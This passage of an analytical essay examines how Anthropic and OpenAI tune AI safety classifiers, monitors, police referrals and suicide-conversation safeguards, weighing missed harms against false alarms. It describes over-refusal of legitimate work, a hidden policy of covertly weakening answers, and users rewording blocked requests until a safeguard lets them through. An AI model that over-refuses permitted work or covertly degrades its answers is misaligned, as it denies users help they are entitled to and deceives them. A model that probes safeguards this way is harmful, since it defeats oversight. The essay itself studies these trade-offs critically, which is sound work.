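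A week after the update, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported a different kind of failure, which Anthropic had disclosed in its own Risk Report. Contractors' exchanges with its models had run without the bioweapon classifiers for 11 months. The 133 million figure isn't a count of misses, since it doesn't show how many exchanges were harmful, if any. But adjusting a threshold doesn't help when the classifier is switched off, and users have no reason to complain about a missing filter because it doesn't interrupt them.

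### The hidden limits on AI development

Another complaint about Fable 5 pushed Anthropic towards more false alarms. The model launched with limits on helping people build frontier language models, for example by designing the systems that train them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Unlike the limits on biology and cybersecurity, these were hidden. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively, through methods such as altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

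Researchers were furious about the policy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. By 11 June it had rewritten the system card to say that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others.

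According to Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduces, people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a blocked request until a version gets through. To withstand this, the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests around the ones it is meant to stop. A hidden classifier can stay narrow because someone who receives a quietly weakened answer doesn't know which wording failed and can't search for a better one. Anthropic had chosen secrecy partly because it meant very few false positives.

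The company therefore warned that users might see more false positives after the change. It hasn't published how many more, and there was little time to find out because the government's order took Fable 5 offline the day after the system card changed.

Visible safeguards may still have been better, even with more false alarms. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can use Opus 4.8's answer or switch to another company's model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend weeks building on it. Secrecy also harms people whose requests were never flagged, because they can't tell whether a poor answer about machine learning was deliberately weakened. If a hidden false alarm is, say, 20 times as harmful as a visible one, the visible classifier could raise ten times as many and still do half the harm. Outsiders can also count visible false alarms, but they had no way to check the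 0.03% figure.

### Complaints about Opus 4.7 and Codex

Claburn mentions that refusals had also bothered security researchers after Claude releases before Fable 5. Users of Claude Opus 4.7 complained about refusals in April 2026, but apparently nobody ran tests on it like those on Fable 5, so the two models' refusal rates can't be compared.

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool. The blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* counts at least ten reports of false alarms on Codex's public issue tracker between April and July 2026, a tiny number for a widely used product. Codex's cyber-risk classifier could send a suspicious request to a less capable model, or hide the answer and warn the user that the account had been flagged. The people affected included system administrators and security staff working on their own organisations' code.

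Guardian, a separate part of Codex, uses a language model to review the tool's actions. On 9 July OpenAI changed Guardian's written instructions. According to the blog post, Guardian then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. In its release notes for 13 July, which the post quotes, OpenAI confirmed that it had restored the previous policy after a "prompting regression".

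The rollback did not change the cyber-risk classifier, which had drawn most of the complaints, but it was a quick and fairly safe remedy for Guardian. Restoring the old instructions couldn't make Guardian more lenient than it had been on 8 July, whereas writing new ones might have. The drawback was that Guardian would miss any real attacks it would have caught only under the withdrawn instructions, and OpenAI has published no estimate of those.

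## OpenAI's police referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Most people whose requests Anthropic or OpenAI wrongly blocked lost only some time. OpenAI also decides when to tell the police about a ChatGPT user. Missing a real threat can lead to deaths, and a false alarm can get an innocent person locked up.

Canadian police say that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. She injured about 25 other people. Ten days later the public learned that OpenAI had already investigated her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

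### The step that failed

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy statement from April, describes how a conversation can be referred to the police. Automated systems, including classifiers, look for signs of misuse. Trained staff read the flagged content and the surrounding conversation, then can dismiss the case, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

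Each step should require stronger evidence than the one before, because a false alarm does more harm at later steps. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account but did not refer it to police. In a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human review, but that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). A better classifier wouldn't have helped, because the miss came at the last threshold, referral to police.

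People disagree about who at OpenAI decided not to alert the police. About a dozen employees discussed doing so and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part, and no court has tested either account.

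If the lawyers are right, OpenAI's investigators and managers applied different thresholds to the same evidence, and changing who applies the criteria would matter more than rewriting them.

OpenAI also missed the second account the user opened after the ban, because its system for catching banned users who return didn't link it to the first. OpenAI found the account only when the police released her name. A lower threshold for calling the police would not have fixed this failure of sensitivity.

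### How much changed before the shooting

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible". A case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, which in effect lowered the threshold for referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria.

OpenAI may have tightened its threshold before the missed referral became known, or even before the shooting, so the case may not support the theory of overcorrection. In a letter 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to help refine the criteria "several months ago". That work must therefore have begun before the shooting.

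The new criteria are harder to date. O'Leary gave a rough date for the experts' involvement but none for the more flexible criteria described in the next paragraph. In *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, Global News took both to be several months old. It asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. OpenAI's public statements narrow the date only slightly.

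| Date | OpenAI's account of when it refers a user |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as a spokesperson later described it | "Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" |
| 26 August 2025 | "May refer" an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| 26 February 2026 | Target, means and timing need not all come up in the conversation |
| 28 April 2026 | "We notify" police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

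The August wording comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which describes a small team of reviewers trained on the company's usage policies and doesn't mention outside experts assessing threats to others. The change therefore most likely happened between September 2025 and January 2026. But this is an inference from a short summary of the rules, and OpenAI has never published the full criteria from before or after the change.

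An earlier public failure could have prompted the change. In August 2025, OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards for users in distress after widely reported cases of people in crisis. Or employees who had argued for more referrals may have persuaded the company.

If the new criteria were in place by the end of 2025, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. OpenAI says it would have reported the shooter's account under those criteria, so such a review would have led to a report before the shooting. Apparently it didn't review old cases until Solomon asked it to. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that, according to Solomon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to do so in early March. OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm this.

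The policy still uses the word "imminent." The attack came eight months after the ban, so reviewers who saw nothing imminent in June 2025 may have been right. If OpenAI would now refer the same conversations, then it is either interpreting "imminent" much more loosely or judging the conversations in hindsight.

Some changes clearly followed the shooting. Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and came away "disappointed". Two days later, O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. So the written rule for referrals had probably changed before the public failure, while public pressure affected how OpenAI applied it and how much it had to reveal.

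### From 30 a year to 200 a quarter

OpenAI typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year before the shooting became news, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 in the third quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before.

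The exact multiple is unreliable because OpenAI hasn't confirmed the older figure, and the two figures may not count the same things. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or type of threat. If OpenAI did review its old cases, some of the 200 referrals may be a backlog, like the care applications that English councils may have delayed in 2008.

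Even so, user growth can't plausibly explain a rise this large. Better detection might explain part of it. But the June account shows that OpenAI had already detected and read cases that it decided not to refer, so it could make many more referrals without detecting anything new. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from a lower threshold.

Quarterly referral counts going back to mid-2025 would show how much the shooting contributed to the increase in referrals. A jump in late 2025 would mean the revised criteria were responsible, while a jump in March 2026, after OpenAI had been using those criteria for months, would mean reviewers had started to apply them differently. OpenAI must have these figures. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 with "relevant data", but the report will cover only the second half of 2026, and OpenAI hasn't committed to including referral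 counts.

### What happened to the people reported

OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It supported this with links to two news stories.

One is about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, credits the arrest with preventing potential harm. That may be true, but it assumes he would have acted.

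The other story concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It seems to be the one described in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), in which OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described a plan to murder his former girlfriend. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The sentence suggests that the court took the danger seriously, and it is the best public evidence that a referral was justified.

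We can't infer much about the 200 from either case. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the Brazilian arrest around 20 June, before the third quarter began. The Florida man wrote his messages in March and had been sentenced by mid-August, so his referral probably also came before the third quarter. OpenAI also chose both examples.

Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that French police arrested a man in Strasbourg in April after the FBI alerted them to questions he had asked ChatGPT. They found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case. The man, who had a history of psychiatric problems, was then committed to hospital against his will. It isn't clear whether the FBI got its information from OpenAI.

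It is hard to say whether the Strasbourg alert was a false alarm. The police found no sign that the man could carry out an attack, but he may have needed treatment, and he may also have been terrified by an armed arrest over some questions. The Brazilian case is also hard to judge because the arrest, like Israel's mobilisation in the spring of 1973, made it impossible to know what would have happened without it.

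Missed threats are easier to see than false alarms in police referrals, unlike in most misuse screening. After an attack, the news names the attacker, the company searches its records for the name, and the public may learn that it had flagged the account. Someone whom the police question and then leave alone has good reason to keep quiet about it. Publicity will therefore tend to lower the threshold for referral, and raising it again would take a wrongful arrest that drew attention comparable to a school shooting.

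### A hundred attackers among a billion users

Suppose ChatGPT has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning a mass attack. An automated system flags 99% of the attackers and one in 10,000 other users. Its sensitivity (d') is about 6, twice that of the good classifier in the earlier example.

It flags 99 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. A flagged user has roughly one chance in 1,000 of being an attacker.

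This is why OpenAI has people read the flagged conversations before it calls the police. Suppose its reviewers recognise 90% of the attackers and wrongly refer one in 1,000 of the harmless users. They would refer about 89 attackers and 100 harmless people, a ratio most police forces would welcome. If they wrongly referred one in 100, the police would get the same 89 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. Reviewers would struggle to achieve even the one-in-100 rate, because the harmless users they see are the ones whose conversations look most like an attacker's.

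Reading 100,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take eight or nine full-time reviewers a year, which would not be very expensive. But OpenAI's workload seems to be much heavier. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of messages. Hiring more reviewers could reduce both missed threats and unnecessary referrals, since rushed reviewers are more likely to make either mistake.

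The example also exaggerates the problem by counting only mass attackers, who are extremely rare. OpenAI refers other threats too, and the Brazilian and Florida cases both involved a threat to somebody the user knew. If 10,000 of the billion users were planning serious violence of any kind, the same system would flag 9,900 of them along with the 100,000 harmless people, so about one in 11 flags would be correct. Judging the 200 referrals therefore requires knowing which kinds of threat they concerned.

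Base rates alone don't settle how many people OpenAI should report, either. Under the rule for setting thresholds, OpenAI should send all 100,000 flags to the police if a missed attack is more than about 1,010 times as bad as a needless referral. Many people would say that eight deaths are worse than a thousand awkward conversations with a police officer, but a needless referral can also lead to 54 days in custody. The 1,010 figure assumes that the police could investigate 100,000 reports properly and would prevent every attack they were warned about. If they prevented one in ten, a missed attack would have to be about 10,100 times as bad. A flood of weak reports could also make the police take each report less seriously.

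### Should companies have to report?

Canadian politicians mostly concluded that OpenAI should not decide alone when to report users to the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the company's February promises "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum reporting threshold for all AI companies, with "clear consequences" for those that failed to report. Canadian privacy law doesn't require private companies to tell the police about troubling behaviour. A commentator in The Tyee (2026) argued that OpenAI had merely agreed to keep making the same unilateral decision "more aggressively", and that the real problem was a "governance vacuum".

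Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people who were at the school filed another thirty complaints on 2 September. British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The province claims that a single call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The week before the province sued, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care and firearms rules. Four days after the province filed its suit, its attorney general was calling for a Criminal Code change to ensure accountability for AI, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

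The argument for a duty to report is strongest in cases like this one. OpenAI had already read the conversations, so telling the police would have reduced the user's privacy less than if nobody had read them. OpenAI's staff could see only what the user typed, whereas the police could have checked for weapons, earlier incidents or worried relatives, and might have found a reason to act or to close the case. A company also has its own interests in the decision. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them.

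No one knows whether a call would have saved anyone. The police would have had to find grounds to intervene in the summer of 2025 and keep the user away from weapons until the following February. OpenAI has refused to give British Columbia the user's conversations, so outsiders can't judge how alarming they were.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a lower, mandatory standard could harm privacy. He said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their email, and he sees no significant difference between email and a chatbot. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive, which she considers dangerous in the wrong hands. ChatGPT does take part in the conversation, unlike an email service, but that difference better supports controlling what ChatGPT tells people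 than reporting more of them. It also doesn't reduce the harm to people whom the company wrongly reports.

Reporting could also make violence harder to detect. People frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. People planning an attack can be more careful about what they type, or switch to an AI model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see their conversations. Both reactions would lower the detector's sensitivity, so a lower threshold would catch fewer extra cases as users learned about it. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

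Users also have little protection against a mistaken referral. OpenAI lets them appeal a ban, but its April policy describes no way to challenge a referral, and they may not learn of one until the police arrive.

Eby's proposed duty to report would penalize companies for failing to report. If they faced no penalty for reporting harmless people, their safest course would be to report anything doubtful, and the police would then have to do the sorting that OpenAI's reviewers do now. A duty limited to cases in which trained reviewers have found a credible threat would avoid most of this. According to the victims' lawyers, it would also have covered the Tumbler Ridge account.

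### Limits that need no sign of intent

The October announcement contained new restrictions on what ChatGPT will discuss. OpenAI says some of them apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even if that detail is available elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

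Other restrictions depend partly on who is asking. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It will give teenagers fewer practical details about weapons and security systems, even if they have shown no violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation with a user who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this keeps happening.

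On the restricted topics, OpenAI has stopped using suspicion to decide how to answer, rather than lowering its threshold for suspicion. The limits apply to everyone, so a historian gets the same reduced answer as a would-be attacker, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%.

Such a rule can still be sensible if the restricted detail is very dangerous or if harmless users hardly need it. Here, harmless users lose little because they can usually find the detail elsewhere, but would-be attackers can too, so withholding it protects the public only slightly. OpenAI may be less concerned about the information than about ChatGPT acting as a patient companion to someone obsessed with past killers. In that case, the rule about fixation addresses the problem more directly, without restricting the historian.

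Ending the conversation has its own risk, because someone fixated on violence may be the person who most needs a reply that calms them down and points them towards help. OpenAI says it is working on these interventions with experts in mental health and violence prevention. It hasn't published evidence on whether people who are cut off seek help, calm down or open another chatbot.

The limits for teenagers will also affect some adults, because OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour. Adults mistaken for teenagers can confirm their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happens.

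The announcement came less than six weeks after British Columbia sued, but the timing doesn't show that the lawsuit caused it. It isn't publicly known whether the Tumbler Ridge user ever asked ChatGPT about earlier attacks, so nobody outside the company and the investigation can tell whether the new limits would have made a difference in that case.

OpenAI has also tried to get better at telling dangerous conversations from harmless ones. ChatGPT can now use short safety summaries to carry warning signs over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reports that in its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, this improved the safety of responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between the old and new responses in everyday chats. The tests measured ChatGPT's answers, not OpenAI's police referrals, but if the results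 hold up in real use, OpenAI has less need for rules that apply regardless of why someone is asking.

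## ChatGPT's limits on mental-health conversations after a teenager's death

OpenAI's safety summaries also cover suicide and self-harm, where the person in danger is the user. The company had been changing ChatGPT's behaviour in this area since the summer of 2025. In August 2025 it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so most of its decisions were about what ChatGPT should say.

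### Seven weeks of tightening

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). They allege that the chatbot discussed suicide with him more than 200 times (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*).

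OpenAI published a safety post on 26 August, after The New York Times reported on the lawsuit. The company admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The model might suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a reply was and let it through. The company said it was "tuning those thresholds".

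A lower threshold could help with the classifiers, but it's a poor fix for safeguards that weaken in long conversations, because it would add false alarms in short ones, where the safeguards already worked better.

A few weeks before the lawsuit, OpenAI had already said that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and that the company was building tools to detect distress. In its August post, OpenAI said it had planned to wait for its next major update before saying more, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it speak sooner. Publicity affected the timing of the announcement, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it also affected how much the rules changed.

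OpenAI soon promised more changes in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September. It would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context, even if the user had chosen a different model. Unlike Anthropic's fallback, this gives the flagged user a more capable model, so a false alarm may do little more than slow the reply. Parents could also link their account to their child's and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress.

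Two weeks later, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) set out separate rules for teenagers. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing, though it would still help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. If a teenager was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and it would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. For users under 18, this reversed the August position on reporting. If OpenAI was unsure of a user's age, it would apply the teenage rules.

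### The relaxation and the adult mode

On 14 October, seven weeks after the safety post, Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions "in most cases". OpenAI planned to allow erotica for verified adults in December.

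On this account, the autumn's strictness was a temporary safety margin that better safeguards made unnecessary. That would be a good reason to loosen the restrictions, but Altman gave no figures for how many harmless conversations they had affected. User complaints also played a part. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) links the announcement to users who found ChatGPT less expressive and missed its old charm. But people can come to depend on a warm and agreeable chatbot, so this isn't quite a complaint about false alarms.

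The announcement drew criticism, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes Altman's defence of it. OpenAI postponed the erotic "adult mode" from December 2025 to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web reports that advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachments, staff doubted that the feature suited the company's mission, and investors saw little to gain from it. Engineers also had trouble filtering out illegal content, and the age estimates were wrong for about 10% of users. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026).

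The 10% figure doesn't distinguish adults mistaken for teenagers from teenagers mistaken for adults. Applying the limits on suicide talk to an adult by mistake is mostly an annoyance, but for erotica the error that matters is giving a teenager access. OpenAI could have used one age estimate with two thresholds, requiring much stronger evidence of adulthood for erotica, but this would have locked out more adults and made the plan even less attractive to investors.

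The rest of the relaxation is harder to trace. OpenAI apparently never published a list of the restrictions it had added that autumn, so outsiders can't check which ones it removed.

### What OpenAI's figures count

Two weeks after Altman's statement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how often these conversations happen and how well the model handles them. The last two columns show how often replies in deliberately difficult test conversations fully met OpenAI's own standard for desired behaviour.

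| Concern | Weekly users | Messages | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The two prevalence figures for suicide have different definitions. The 0.15% is the share of users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% is the share of messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, a broader category. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts 0.15% of 800 million weekly users at 1.2 million people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same share would be about 1.35 million.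 OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer share.

The 91% score covers both detection and response, since a reply can fail because the model missed the danger or because it detected the danger and answered badly. OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test, so the 9% failure rate doesn't describe ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that failures in users' actual conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% since August. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the newer model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about which answers were undesirable. The 91% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's rules more than agreement with clinicians in general.

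The biggest omission is the rate of needless interventions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives", and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, but doesn't say how many it tolerates. A model that offered a crisis line to every nurse or novelist who asked about overdoses might still do very well on a test made up of conversations with people in real distress.

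### When a refusal does harm

In most misuse screening, a refusal prevents harm but causes some inconvenience. That doesn't hold when somebody tells a chatbot that they want to die. They often haven't asked for anything it could refuse, and a scripted refusal can leave them without support. *"Even GPT Can Reject Me"*, a 2025 paper on "abrupt refusal secondary harm", describes users who felt rejected when a sympathetic conversation suddenly turned into a disclaimer. Some said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". These accounts of how refusals feel don't show how often a refusal makes someone less safe.

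*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study based on 53 survey responses and 16 interviews with users and mental health professionals, treats a refusal as a process. That process includes what the user expected, the wording of the refusal, the resources it suggests, and what the user does next. Most of the choices that matter go beyond whether to refuse or comply. A chatbot can withhold dangerous information and keep talking, and in the same reply it can ask whether the user is safe, give a hotline number, or encourage them to call a friend.

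The best experimental evidence comes from *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), which tested how eight models replied to social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Another model graded each reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information. Most of the models hardly ever refused, but between 18% and 64% of their replies to posts from a Reddit support forum had at least one fault.

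Goel and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing refusals. Telling the models which suicide-related themes a post contained made the most refusal-prone ones refuse less, but faulty replies to the Reddit posts increased in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. They also removed the internal signal associated with refusing harmful requests from two models. On a set of posts chosen to include many refusals, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 34% to almost zero, but its faulty replies rose from 48% to 72%. A protocol written with clinicians worked better. It told the models how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and suggest support. It reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons and also reduced refusals in the models that refused most.

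The grader was an AI model, and it may have given higher scores to replies that followed a protocol resembling its own checklist. Most of the models tested were small. Still, the experiment is a warning to companies that respond to complaints about refusals simply by training their models to refuse less.

A model can also fail after recognising a crisis, and scoring only detection would miss that failure. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one action the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service.

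Many people turn down the first referral, and *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how 11 chatbots respond when they do. The chatbots asked about the user's safety in 50–63% of cases, depending on which judge scored the replies, and offered to continue the conversation about as often. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open-source model nearly always expressed empathy but was inconsistent about acknowledging the risk and seldom invited the person to keep talking. That model both under-detected risk and withdrew from the conversation.

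Staying in the conversation has dangers too. According to Platformer, the Raines' amended complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged and told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when someone discussed self-harm. Goel and colleagues note that suicide-prevention guidance also favours staying engaged, so whether the alleged instruction was reckless depends on what else the model had to do during the conversation.

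Users at the highest risk may not want the strongest intervention. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Respondents overall ranked honesty above warmth, and the more severe their problems, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year also reported more harmful behaviour from chatbots, so their dislike of escalation isn't a reason to drop the safeguards, but it does suggest that a clumsy intervention could drive away the people it is meant to help.

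### Studies that count both errors

Several studies measure missed cases and false alarms, which OpenAI's figures leave out. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that its filter missed four messages about suicide and raised 17 false alarms. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) gives both error rates for an emotional-support model that switches to crisis intervention when it detects high risk. The table below shows d' and c calculated from those rates, assuming two bell curves of equal width. The last column applies the rates to OpenAI's estimate that one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts.

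| Detector | Risky cases caught | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Flags correct in its own test | Flags correct at 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis filter | 97% | 2.2% | 3.9 | 0.09 | 88% | 2% |
| Emotional-support model | 81% | 3.1% | 2.7 | 0.50 | 96% | 1% |

The support model is a weaker detector than the filter but has higher precision, because about half of its test cases were high-risk, compared with about one in seven of the filter's. According to its paper, high precision protects human supervisors from alert fatigue. But at OpenAI's base rate, those supervisors would get about 30,000 false alarms and 400 real ones per million messages. False-alarm rates should be lower in practice, since most messages to ChatGPT are about things like homework and look nothing like a crisis. Even a rate of 0.1%, though, would produce two false alarms for every real case the filter caught,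 which may be acceptable if a flag only brings up a small banner with a phone number.

Studies mostly find that chatbots judge suicide risk poorly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, concludes that chatbots assess very high and very low risk well but intermediate risk badly. In one study it covers, the chatbots underrated the most urgent cases and overrated the least urgent, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every patient. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND comparison in which Gemini avoided questions about suicide regardless of their risk, but chatbots also answered some dangerous questions directly.

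*Large language models for late-life depression* compared how urgently three chatbots said a patient needed help. ChatGPT understated the urgency in 10% of its responses and overstated it in 8%. Gemini understated it in 16% and overstated it in 9%, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao did so in 22% and 11%. The differences in overstatement could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the chatbots that understated urgency more often overstated it less often.

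The most worrying result comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for medical questions. A crisis banner appeared in all 16 responses to one suicidal patient, but in none of 16 when normal test results were added to the description, although the danger was the same. In further tests, the banner appeared for only four of 14 case descriptions and was less reliable in more serious cases. If the system scores serious cases lower than mild ones, lowering the threshold for showing the banner will add mild cases before serious ones.

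### Following risk over time

In 2026 OpenAI worked on both detection and the choice of responses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name someone the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. When the automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests contacting them first. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they are concerned, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that includes none of the conversation.

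A false alarm then leads to an awkward call from a friend. But people have to sign up. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others, and people who feel that way may be reluctant to nominate anyone.

The safety summaries followed a week later. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It also trained the model to notice risk that builds up within a conversation, having admitted in August 2025 that the model was weak at this. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

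This is the right kind of remedy, because context can distinguish between two people who type the same sentence. But the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an error in one could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in later conversations. OpenAI's only published check for overreaction was the test of users' preferences in everyday chats. Needless interventions are much more likely with people who are grieving or who work on a crisis line, and would barely affect an average over everyday chats.

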